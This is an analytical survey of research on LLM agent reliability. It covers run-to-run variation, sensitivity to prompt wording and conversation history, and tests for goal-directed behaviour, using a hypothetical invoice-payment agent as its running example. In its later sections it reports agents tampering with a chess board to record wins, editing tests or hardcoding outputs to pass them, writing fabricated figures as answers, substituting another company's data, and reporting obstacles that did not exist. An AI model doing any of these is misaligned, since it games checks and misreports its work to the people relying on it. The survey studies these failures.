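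Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold. In some, the standard deviation was higher than at the recommended temperature, though these increases may not be real, since ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The lower setting did delay the first difference between runs. For the model DeepSWE-preview on the simpler scaffold, two runs typically first differed at token 5 with a temperature of 1 and at token 56 with a temperature of 0. Both points are within the first 1% of the run, which may explain why the spread was no smaller. Once two runs have different contexts, the size of the first difference matters little.

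An average score also conceals whether an agent solves the same problems every time. Bjarnason and colleagues use two measures for this. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent makes m attempts at each of N problems and succeeds c_i times on problem i, the estimates are

pass@k = (1/N) Σ [1 − C(m − c_i, k) / C(m, k)]

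pass^k = (1/N) Σ C(c_i, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose an agent solves a problem in eight of ten attempts. Any five of those attempts include at least three successes, so the problem contributes 100% to pass@5. Of the 252 ways to choose five attempts, 56 contain only successes, so it contributes just 22% to pass^5.

DeepSWE-preview, on the scaffold its developers had used in training, solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it would on average solve 52.9% of the problems at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5). It would fail every time on about 47% and get mixed results on about 37%. If chance played no part, the agent would solve the same problems every time, and both measures would equal 34.4%. If instead every problem had the same 34.4% chance of success on each attempt, pass@5 would be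 about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The agent's actual results lie between these two extremes.

The mixed results contradict IEC 61508's "fails once, fails always" rule for software, and they are also common in stronger agents. Devstral-2, the best model in the experiment, had a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1% on the simpler scaffold, so about 27% of its results were mixed. All three models are open and fairly small by the standards of the leading companies, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems.

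### Where runs part

Bjarnason and colleagues located the first token that differed, but many such differences are mere wording. Two other studies compared what agents did.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email, which produced 1,140 traces of tool calls. The temperature was 1, and the simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input. Yagubyan scored how similar the sequences of tools were, with 1 meaning identical, and separately scored how closely the inputs to the tools matched. The average was 0.87 for the sequences and 0.69 for the inputs. The final messages were identical in fewer than 5% of cases. The agents therefore tended to follow the same procedure but fill in the details differently.

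Yagubyan also found that tasks succeeded more often when sequences were more consistent. In the half of the cases with more consistent sequences, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the other half. Consistency of the inputs did not predict success, and Yagubyan calls variation in them benign. That is probably true of a search query or the body of an email, but it would not be true of the payment agent's most important input, the order number, because changing one digit would apply the payment to the wrong order.

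The amount of random variation depended on the task. When Yagubyan gave vague requests such as "What should I focus on this week?", the score for matching inputs was 0.52, compared with 0.72 for the other tasks. The context was the same in every run of a task, so changes in context didn't cause the variation. But a vague request leaves several reasonable courses of action open, so the probabilities are presumably spread more evenly and sampling produces more varied results. An engineer can therefore reduce random variation by changing the context.

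According to the study, 60% of first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps, and Yagubyan suggests that a monitor could catch most variation by checking only those steps. The finding is less useful than it sounds because the tasks were short and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Easy tasks took 1.9 tool calls on average and hard ones 3.0, so runs had few later steps in which to diverge.

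*Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (Gupta, Bhatia and Li, 2026) studied a deployed agent that answers questions about software products by searching their documentation. The agent attempted each of 739 questions ten times with the same model, tools, documents and settings. It found the page containing the answer in 61.5% of runs. It found the page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, and in all ten runs for 50.9%.

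Ten runs of a question give 45 pairs of answers. Gupta and colleagues had a language model judge whether the two answers in each pair were equivalent, and 8,092 pairs, about a quarter of the total, were not. For these pairs, they looked for the first step at which the agent had acted differently. In 43.9% of them, the runs first differed in retrieval, meaning the number, type or content of the searches. The most frequent single difference, in 20.1% of the pairs, was how many searches the agent started at once in the first round. Another 17.0% first differed in the model's reasoning, and 12.2% differed because one run took extra steps. In 18.0%, the search steps matched and only the answers differed. In 185 of these pairs, the two answers contradicted each other on a matter of fact, such as whether a user can reset a production sandbox.

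Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the inconsistency comes from planning the searches and suggest fixing such decisions in advance. Their figures support this only in part. The figures leave out pairs with equivalent answers, so we don't know how often those pairs also began with different searches. If they did so just as often, different searches would not explain why answers differ. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the shares also depend on the similarity thresholds they chose. They have not yet tested whether fixing the number of searches makes the answers more consistent.

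### When random variation helps

When an agent can either fail or succeed on the same problem, running it again is useful if someone can recognise a success. DeepSWE-preview solves 34.4% of problems with one attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts. Programmers can often benefit from repeated attempts because they can use automatic tests to find one that worked. Self-consistency, a related technique, samples several lines of reasoning for the same question and takes the most common answer.

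Randomness can also help within a single attempt. On the simpler scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at a temperature of 1 but only 20.4% at 0. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the gain to exploration, since an agent that doesn't always take the most likely next step may find a better approach. The effect isn't general, since Devstral-2 scored 63.5% at its recommended temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at 0, a difference well within chance. DeepSWE-preview's developers recommend a temperature of 1, and the model may do badly at 0 partly because 0 is far from the conditions they tuned it for.

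Running the payment agent several times and choosing the best run would not work, because each run could pay the same invoice again. For an agent whose actions are hard to undo, pass^k is the more relevant measure. A company would also have reason to lower the temperature for the payment step, even if it used a higher temperature for a step that only searches for documents.

### A different plan is not evidence of a reason

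Suppose the payment agent sends the order number straight to the matching service in one run and opens the order record first in another. If both runs started from the same context and environment, the difference between them comes from a sampling draw or a rounding error. Both plans may be sensible ways to get the invoice paid, so an analyst can explain each of them by the task. But because the second run looks more careful, the analyst might also wrongly conclude that something about the invoice called for an extra check.

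We can't settle the question by reading the model's reasoning. In the Django case, the second run's reasoning mentions checking the source code with a search tool, which reads like a deliberate choice to look more widely. But the model produces its reasoning token by token, like the rest of its output, and the two runs first diverged in the reasoning. At most, the reasoning describes the plan the agent then followed, but it can't show that the agent would have followed a different plan under different conditions.

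The same problem arises when conditions have changed. Suppose the matching service is down and the agent opens the order record. If the agent also opens the record in 30% of runs in which the service works, this single run is weak evidence that it was responding to the outage, because it might well have opened the record anyway. If it opened the record in 19 of 20 runs during outages, that would be strong evidence. An analyst therefore needs to know how often the behaviour occurs when nothing has changed before attributing it to a change, whether in the state of a tool or merely in the wording of an email.

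## Sensitivity to wording and context

An agent's behaviour can vary even if engineers remove every source of chance. Suppose they run the payment agent at temperature 0, with kernels that always add numbers in the same order, and keep every tool in the same state. The agent then does the same thing whenever it reads the same email. But the model computes its probabilities from the whole context, so changing the email's layout changes those probabilities and may change the agent's action. In the formula for the failure rate, f(s) is then 0 or 1 for every situation, as it is for a conventional program.

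Repeating a test in one context can't uncover failures that occur only in another. A hundred runs could all succeed on the old layout, and the agent could still fail on the new one. The tester has to change the email and then judge whether the agent should have acted differently. A new layout shouldn't affect what the payment agent does, and a long record of earlier invoices shouldn't cause it to make mistakes, but it should act differently when the matching service rejects an order.

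### Layout, order and paraphrase

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much a model's accuracy depends on prompt formatting. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The formats differed in capitalization, separators, spacing and option numbering, while the worked examples and their order stayed the same. For each task, they sampled ten formats and calculated the spread, the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst.

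The median spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest, for the open model LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Larger models, additional examples and training to follow instructions did not eliminate the effect. For most of these results, an answer counted as correct if the model gave it the highest probability among the valid options. This method doesn't sample tokens, so sampling can't explain the spread in those results. A typical change of format has a smaller effect than a switch from the best to the worst.

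No format was best for every model. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format 14% of the time. A company that finds a good prompt format may therefore have to search again when it changes models.

Researchers only partly understand why layout matters. A model turns every token into numbers and combines them with no built-in separation between layout and content, so it has to learn in training which differences to ignore. Sclar and colleagues found that performance tended to vary more across formats when the formats were easier to tell apart from the model's internal representation of the prompt. This correlation is consistent with information about the format reaching the later stages of the computation and affecting the answer there, but it doesn't establish that this happens.

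These were single answers from models that are now old. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that in an agent, a misread instruction can also affect every later action. Rewording can even change whether an agent starts work. *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of agents with open-ended prompts in public-service settings, tested each wording ten times. With the original prompt, a Qwen model said in 60% of runs that it needed an instruction. With one rewording of the same meaning it never said so, and with another it said so every time. If the two rewordings had the same effect, the probability of getting 0 out of 10 with the first and 10 out of 10 with the second would be at most 0.25^10, or about one in a million. This is the most striking result from a small test, but chance is not a plausible explanation.

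Other agents are much less sensitive to wording. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that switching between three prepared phrasings of each request barely changed the scores (0.30 against 0.33 for one version of the agent and 0.98 against 0.97 for another). Newly written phrasings also made no detectable difference to agents that worked from the raw transcript or a checklist, but they lowered the scores of versions in which a separate component matched each request to a step in the plan. Nearly all the mismatches came from the phrase "the major equipment acquisition", which the component assigned to a neighbouring step. Fixing this failure would therefore mean changing that component rather than the language model.

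### Rewording compared with tool faults

Rabanser and colleagues applied their separate measures of consistency and robustness to agents built on 15 models from 2024 to 2026, the latest being GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that involves web searches and files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

To measure consistency, they ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, then

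outcome consistency = (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks.

Five successes and five failures both score 1, because the measure concerns variation, not ability. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Scores were low even for recent models.

The test of robustness to rewording uses five versions of each instruction, which GPT-4o wrote with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of hurried users. One version of a question about Paris reads "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". The score is a capped ratio of accuracies, like the score for tool faults. Another score, calculated the same way, covers changes to the format of data and tools, such as renamed fields and different date styles.

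A robustness score that divides one average by another can hide changes in behaviour. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks that it used to solve and solve ten that it used to fail, its score is still 1. The score measures only the overall change in accuracy, so it can understate an agent's sensitivity to wording.

Rewording hurt agents most. Scores for tool faults and format changes were close to the maximum for most models, while scores for rewording varied widely. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of the results by the same group, calls this counterintuitive, since one might expect a broken tool to cause more trouble than a casually worded request. The losses were mainly on GAIA, and most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service agent has only a few valid sequences of tool calls, so a slight misreading does little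 harm, whereas an agent on the open web may begin a different search and move further from the answer at each step.

The high scores for tool faults are weaker evidence than they seem. The experiment introduced a fault into 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode, the program around the tool automatically retried each failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so only about 2% of calls reached the agent as faults. An agent that makes 20 calls would meet at least one fault in about a third of its runs. In the rewording test, by contrast, every run began with an altered instruction.

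In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite order. They tested two agents on programming, data and function-calling tasks. When they paraphrased the instructions, translated them into another language and back, or added irrelevant text, outcomes agreed fairly often across versions, with scores of 0.75 to 0.90. Changes to the task's environment did more harm. In the most extreme case, the function-calling test required XML instead of JSON (both common data formats), and the accuracy of an agent using Kimi-K2 fell to 0.1%. The model had written XML with mismatched tags and missing brackets, although the same calls succeeded in JSON.

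Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each group changed. Rabanser and colleagues renamed fields but had software translate the names back before each call ran, so the agent only had to copy the names it saw. Raj and colleagues required a format that Kimi-K2 could not write reliably. That requirement was also relevant to the task, so the agent was right to respond to it. Without a common scale for the size of a change, neither study can show whether rewording is generally worse or better than a change of environment.

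### Long histories and several turns

An agent's context accumulates history, some of it useful and some of it out of date, irrelevant or wrong. The best-known experiment on the effect of such history concerns conversations.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete instructions from six kinds of task and split each into pieces. In one example, the pieces include that a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, that two melt every 15 minutes, and that he wants 60. A language model simulating the user revealed at most one piece per turn. They tested 15 models and ran each instruction ten times in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

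When models received an instruction in pieces over several turns, their performance was on average 39% lower than when they received it all at once. To test whether rephrasing the instruction into pieces caused the loss, Laban and Hayashi also gave models all the pieces as a list in a single turn. Models then kept 95.1% of their original performance, so most of the loss came from spreading the information over several turns. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) uses the same control for questions that a model answers from retrieved documents, and requires the list to preserve at least 80% of the original score.

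In the snowball problem, a model given the rate of 20 snowballs an hour and the target of 60, but not the melting rate, may answer three hours. The correct answer is five, because eight snowballs melt each hour. Laban and Hayashi found that models often answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on their earlier answers. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last turns.

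Another of their tests helps to isolate the effect of the conversation history. After giving the information in pieces, the simulated user restated every piece in one last turn. GPT-4o scored 76.6, compared with 59.1 without the restatement and 90.9 when it saw the pieces only as a list. In the last turn, the model had all the information together, as it did with the list, but its context also contained the earlier conversation and its own attempts. That extra text seems to have lowered its score by about 14 points.

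*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the experimenters in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* shuffled the order of the pieces, which could make a user change a variable before defining it. Laban and Hayashi describe the procedure differently, with the first piece always stating the overall aim and the simulated user choosing whichever remaining piece fitted best. A later experiment, *Found in Conversation* (2026), also found a loss, with drops of at least 31%, and reports a training method that recovered 75% to 100% of the gap. Developers can therefore reduce a model's sensitivity to a conversation's history through training.

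Models also differ considerably in how they handle long histories. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of personal assistants that work with text and images, GPT-5 kept 94% of its correct answers after a long conversation, while open models lost far more. Two of the open models did not call their retrieval tool even when they could no longer use the evidence in the conversation.

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, as agents on longer tasks. They altered one of four things: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier work, or the description of the tools. Each alteration removed information, added irrelevant information or made something incorrect, which gives 12 combinations. They applied every combination to 25 professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, and to 25 tasks that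 use several software applications.

Every model did worse on both sets, losing an average of 21.8% of the original score on the professional tasks and 26.4% on the software tasks. Xu and colleagues broke down the results for five of the models and found that irrelevant additions lowered scores on the professional tasks more than missing or incorrect information did. Distraction is therefore still a problem for current agents, though to varying degrees. On the professional tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 88.0 to 47.0.

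An agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, even if the task is unaltered. Xu and colleagues ran each altered version only once, so their claim that any difference between an original task and its altered version is attributable to the alteration is too strong. Averages over 300 altered runs per set are more reliable than single pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fall is hard to attribute to chance, but Kimi-K3's, from 40.0 to 39.0, could easily be due to it.

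### Facts that should change behaviour

An agent has to respond to context to be useful, and the payment agent would be dangerous if it did the same thing whatever it read. Sensitivity to context is therefore not a defect in itself, and an analyst has to consider both whether the agent's behaviour changed and whether the change in context matters to the task.

| Change in context | Agent acts differently | Agent acts the same |
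|---|---|---|
| Does not matter (new email layout) | Error: sends the earlier order number | Correct: sends the current order number |
| Matters (service rejects the order) | Correct: withholds the payment | Error: pays anyway |

The mechanism is the same in all four cases. The rejection reaches the model as text, just as the new layout does, and both alter the probabilities of the next tokens. The task distinguishes the cases, so nobody can classify a change by looking at the model alone. Classification can also be hard. A new layout does not affect which order number is current, but it may be a sign that the invoice is forged. If the company wants its agent to watch for fraud, a test that rewards the agent for ignoring the layout measures the wrong behaviour.

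Some of the alterations in Xu and colleagues' experiment test whether agents respond when they should. In one task about a company takeover, the experimenters removed a figure needed to calculate the answer. The simulated user would supply it if asked, so the correct response was to ask. Among the software tasks, removing information from the user's request did more damage than any other combination.

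Agents may do worst when nothing signals that a fact has changed. In a closer study of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. Xu and colleagues explain that a call based on a false description still runs without an error message, so the agent has no sign that it has misunderstood the tool. The payment agent would have the same problem if the matching service began to return "confirmed" for orders it had only received.

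Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after solving the original. The agent rarely questioned the altered information and often passed it on without checking it. Because they chose only failed runs, they left out any in which the agent noticed the problem and recovered. The sample therefore shows how the agent tends to behave when it fails, but can't be used to estimate how often it notices such problems.

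### Wording that passes from one agent to the next

A company may divide the payment work between two agents. One reads the supplier's email and writes a summary, and the payment agent works from the summary. If the first agent samples its tokens, its summaries of the same email will differ between runs. Because the summary's wording is part of the payment agent's context, random variation in the first agent changes the context of the second.

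For a given email, let Q(w) be how often the first agent writes the summary w, and g(w) the chance that the payment agent fails when it reads w. Then

P(failure) = Σ Q(w) × g(w), summed over all summaries w.

Suppose that, given the same email, the first agent writes "Order 5710, replacing 5170" in 70% of runs and "Orders 5170 and 5710" in the other 30%. The payment agent is deterministic, and it always handles the first summary correctly and always picks the wrong number from the second. The two agents together therefore fail on 30% of runs. A tester who saved one summary and reran only the payment agent would see it fail either every time or never. Lowering the payment agent's temperature would not help, but making the first agent fill in a field called "current order number" probably would.

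The wording of a manager's instruction, a supplier's email or a colleague's note also becomes context for whichever agent reads it, and that agent's output becomes context for the next. Each agent can pass on a difference in its input or remove it. If the first agent extracts the order number correctly from either layout of the email, the difference in layout doesn't reach the payment agent.

In a supplementary test, Laban and Hayashi varied the temperature of the simulated user separately from that of the model under test. They measured unreliability as the gap between a model's 90th and 10th percentile scores on the same instruction. With the full instruction in one turn, lowering GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the gap from 17.8 points to 2.8. In conversation, with GPT-4o at temperature 0, the gap was still 31.8 points when the simulated user's temperature was 1 and around 30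 when it was also 0.

Lowering the temperature of one participant therefore did not make the conversation repeatable. It is less clear how much of the remaining gap came from the user's wording. If the user's random choice of words had been the main cause, setting its temperature to 0 should have narrowed the gap more than it did. Instead, small numerical differences in either model may have grown over several turns. A more direct test would replay the same recorded user messages in every run and measure how much of the gap disappeared.

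### The comparison with people

Wording influences people too. Patients, for example, may choose differently when a doctor gives a treatment's survival rate instead of its death rate. If clerks are as easily swayed as agents, sensitivity to wording would be no reason to prefer a clerk.

The experiments above tested only models, so they can't settle the matter. Rabanser and colleagues note that people typically answer more than 90% of GAIA questions correctly, but they did not give people the reworded questions. Comparing an agent's losses with a psychologist's results on medical choices would also be misleading, because the tasks and the changes in wording are different.

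A fair comparison would require giving trained clerks and agents the same invoices, in the same set of wordings, with the same tools and instructions, and measuring how often each group's decisions differ even when the wording stays the same. In a hypothetical example, if two runs of an agent disagreed on 10% of invoices with identical wording and 18% with different wording, the change of wording would account for 8 percentage points. If two clerks disagreed on 12% with identical wording and 15% with different wording, it would account for 3 points. Clerks remember invoices, so the experimenter would have to give the two wordings to different clerks or leave a long gap between them. The invoices should also include changes that matter, such as a rejected order, because otherwise a clerk or an agent could make consistent decisions across wordings simply by not reading closely.

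Companies already design forms, checklists and standard phrases because wording affects people. Even if people turned out to be as sensitive to wording as agents are, that would only be a reason to take the same care with what agents read.

### Responding to a fact and pursuing a goal

When the matching service rejects an order and the payment agent withholds the money, the agent has responded correctly to a relevant fact. This doesn't show that it acted in order to protect the company from a bad payment, because a short script could do the same, with one line that pays if the service returns "confirmed" and another that stops if it returns "rejected". The script would do better than many agents on both rows of the table, since it responds to the relevant fact every time and ignores the layout of the email, yet its behavior can be explained without attributing a goal to it.

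The same applies to the outage, when the agent did the matching itself and seemed to be looking for another way to get the supplier paid. A third line in the script could produce that behaviour by telling the agent to open the order record and compare if the service returns an error. A model may have learned a similar fixed response from training examples. An analyst who has seen the agent respond only to this obstacle can't tell whether it was following such a rule or would have looked for another way to pay if the order record had been missing too.

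## Goal-directed improvisation

When the matching service is down and the payment agent itself compares the invoice with the order record, it still pays the supplier, but by a different means. Purposive adjustment is this kind of change of means in response to an obstacle. The definition covers only behaviour, so a script with one fallback line also meets it, though very narrowly. An analyst would have a much better reason to describe an agent's behaviour in terms of a goal if the agent also found a way to pay when the order record was missing, and another when the payment tool rejected the invoice date.

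### Tests for purpose, from James to causal models

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), compares Romeo with iron filings. Filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet they press against the card and never go round it. Romeo also takes the straightest line to Juliet, but if there is a wall between them he climbs it or finds another way. In James's terms, the filings' path is fixed, while Romeo can change his path to reach a fixed end.

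James takes such behaviour as a sign of mind, but an observer can apply his test by watching what a creature does. One of his examples is a headless frog. If an experimenter puts acid on its right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes argued that a mere trigger mechanism would have moved only the stump. James leaves open whether they were right, and the frog is a difficult case for anyone who thinks the test detects consciousness. He also doesn't explain how a physical system could come to vary its means this way.

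Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, propose negative feedback as a mechanism for purposeful behaviour that machines can have too. A system receives signals about how far it is from its goal and uses them to reduce the distance. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target is purposeful in this sense, but a clock isn't, because its movement has no particular final state. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that their broader definition of purpose, behaviour that someone "may" interpret as directed to a goal, is vague, and they gain precision by concentrating on feedback. They also describe how feedback can fail when a machine corrects too strongly, swings further each time and misses the target.

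A system can use feedback without being able to switch to a different kind of means. The torpedo only turns its rudder more or less. If the rudder jams, it has no other way to steer and is no better off than the filings behind the card.

William Powers was an American engineer who developed a control theory of behaviour. His book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) describes a test for identifying the controlled variable, which is the outcome a system keeps steady. The observer guesses a variable, works out how far a disturbance would move it if the system did nothing, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves much less than expected because of the system's own actions, the observer keeps the guess. The observer should also check that the system can sense the variable, and that control fails when something blocks the sensing.

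Suppose an open window would cool a room by 8 degrees in an hour, but the temperature drops by only half a degree because the heater runs. The heating system has cancelled 1 − 0.5/8, or about 94%, of the disturbance. The same calculation works for the payment agent. If the share of invoices paid on time would fall from 98% to 0 during an outage, but falls only to 93%, the agent has cancelled about 95% of the effect. Over the same period, the share of payments that the service confirmed beforehand falls to 0. The agent keeps payments going but does nothing to preserve the confirmation. Powers's test exposes such differences well, but it needs a reliable estimate of what would happen if the system did nothing, and it doesn't explain how the system finds a new means.

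The most formal criterion comes from Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse on ice with a square to its left and one to its right. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The chance of getting the cheese is then

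going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30.

If the ice gets so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times out of four, the two figures swap. Once the mouse has learned this, it will go left to reach the cheese on the right. Until then it will keep going right, so the definition applies only if the system can find out about the change.

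This definition excludes things that produce a useful outcome by accident. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A thermostat is also excluded, because if somebody alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, since the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. They treat most policies learned by reinforcement learning (training by reward) in the same way, because only a new round of training would change the policy.

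A language model's parameters are usually frozen too, but its context can change during a run. The model can find out from a tool description or an error message that an action no longer has its usual effect, and may then change its next action. An agent can therefore pass the test within one run, while a frozen policy without such information would fail it.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the result depends on how the analyst draws the causal model. In Kenton and colleagues' scheme, some variables describe events and others, called mechanisms, describe how events depend on one another. But the scheme doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same system can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent in only one of the drawings. The payment agent has this problem because its behaviour fits two descriptions. An analyst could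 say that the outage changes what a call to the service does and the agent adapts its policy in response, or that the error message is one more input to a fixed policy that already covers errors.

None of the four criteria requires the system to be conscious. They differ mainly in the behaviour they require. For the payment agent, the most useful requirements are James's, that the means vary, and Powers's, that the outcome be named.

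### How an agent gets round an obstacle

Improvisation by a language-model agent has five steps, and it can fail at any of them. The agent meets an obstacle, some sign of the obstacle enters its context, the model produces an alternative, the program carries it out, and the agent checks the result against the goal.

Roig (2025) read 900 trajectories by hand for *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, 30 from each of three open models on each of ten tasks. The models were Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, and the tasks involved files, long texts, spreadsheets and databases. An agent had at most 20 turns and could call one tool per turn.

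Many runs completed the whole sequence. One task was to create two files in a directory, but the instructions didn't mention that the directory didn't exist. In some runs, the DeepSeek agent tried to write the first file, received an error message, created the directory and then wrote both files. The Llama agent usually began by sending several tool calls at once. Only one was allowed at a time, but a software patch had accidentally deleted that rule from its instructions. After one or more error messages, it sent its calls one at a time, and it completed this task in all 30 runs.

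Agents sometimes stop because of an obstacle that doesn't exist. Granite failed one database task in 11 of 30 runs. In 4 of those 11 runs, it retrieved a description of the tables, including the one it needed, then reported that a necessary table was missing and recorded no answer.

A real obstacle may also leave no visible sign in the context. If an agent searches for the region "SW" and the database uses a different code, the query returns 0, which looks like an ordinary answer, instead of an error. Granite and Llama accepted such zeros. On a simpler task with the same kind of data, DeepSeek looked up the valid region codes before filtering in 27 of 30 runs, so in those runs it did not depend on an error message.

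Even a clear error message doesn't guarantee that an agent will find a suitable alternative. In one run, Granite left the final brace off a tool call, and the program returned an error message saying that the request had to be valid JSON. In 19 more attempts, Granite repeated the call, changed punctuation that was already correct, and switched to a different tool, but it never added the brace.

A good alternative only helps if the program runs it. Llama once wrote code to extract the lines it needed but didn't put the code in a tool call. On the hardest spreadsheet task, it failed 28 of 30 runs, and in 14 of these it began repeating fragments of text while correcting its code.

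The last step, checking the result, rescued many runs. When Llama had to find the average age of a company's customers, it often guessed the wrong column name. It had written its code to avoid crashing, so the code output an average of 0. The agent then read the output file, treated this average as impossible, looked up the real column names and fixed the code. It recovered this way in 21 of its 22 successful runs on the task. But in one of the failed runs, after repeated errors, it proposed a "hypothetical example" with 100 customers and an average age of 35.5, and wrote those figures to the file as its answer.

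Roig concludes that DeepSeek V3.1 did best because it recovered from errors rather than avoiding them. It scored 92.2% on the full set of 19 tasks, while the earlier DeepSeek V3, with the same architecture, scored 59.4%. Roig attributes the difference to further training for agent work. That is likely, although comparing two models can't show which part of the training mattered. All three agents also ran without an extended reasoning stage, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems, although the ways they failed will probably persist longer than the rates.

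The most instructive failure occurred in a database task where some questions concerned a company that wasn't in the records. The expected answer was 0. In some runs, DeepSeek searched for the company, correctly found that it was missing, and then reported the figures of a company with a similar name. In others, it dropped the company from the query and reported totals for all companies. Llama also made substitutions. Arguably, "not found" would also have been a sensible answer, but another company's figures are clearly wrong.

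Roig's benchmark also includes an easier version of the task, with instructions to examine the structure of the database first and to answer 0 for any missing company. Over 240 runs of each version, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 52.9% to 87.5%. Because the easier version added both instructions at once, the figures don't show how much each contributed, though Roig reports that confusion over missing companies almost disappeared.

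### The outcome that stays fixed

DeepSeek's substitution preserved an outcome, because every question had a number beside it, but the user wanted numbers about a particular company. The same run can keep one outcome and lose another, as the payment agent's does during an outage, so an analyst has to name the outcome before calling a change purposive.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants. For example, passing an automatic test is a proxy for working software. An agent that passes the test by the usual means, repairing the fault, also achieves the user's purpose. If it can't repair the fault, it may still pass by editing the test, or by writing code that returns the expected value for the test's inputs and nothing useful for any others. Both are purposive adjustments, because the agent responds to an obstacle by changing its means and preserves an outcome. But that outcome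 is only a passed test, and the user still doesn't have working software.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) discusses an experiment in which agents played against Stockfish, a much stronger chess program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. Agents were more likely to tamper with the game when the experimenters told them that normal play could not win. Tampering could still produce a recorded win, but the record would not show how well the agent plays chess.

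A successful result doesn't show which outcome the agent was preserving. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that success becomes weaker evidence of the right goals as systems become more capable. A system with other objectives may behave helpfully because doing so serves those objectives. In the payment agent's case, the ambiguity doesn't require a hidden objective. If the company's monitoring counts paid invoices, an agent that pays after confirmation and one that pays regardless look the same until the service fails.

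### Measuring how fully an agent pursues its goal

An agent may fail to keep an outcome because it lacks the ability, or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

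GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

R is the agent's average result, R₀ is the average from choosing actions at random, and R* is the average the agent would get by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means the agent fully uses its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

Everitt and colleagues use simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the agent has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%, so repeated measurements give a better estimate. To find R*, they tested each skill separately and simulated how well an agent with those skills could do. Suppose that random towers average 15 cm, R* is 16.8 cm, and the agent actually averages 16.2 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

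Most of the eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when finding a block's height was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and then built a poor tower without measuring again. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved results somewhat but didn't eliminate the shortfall.

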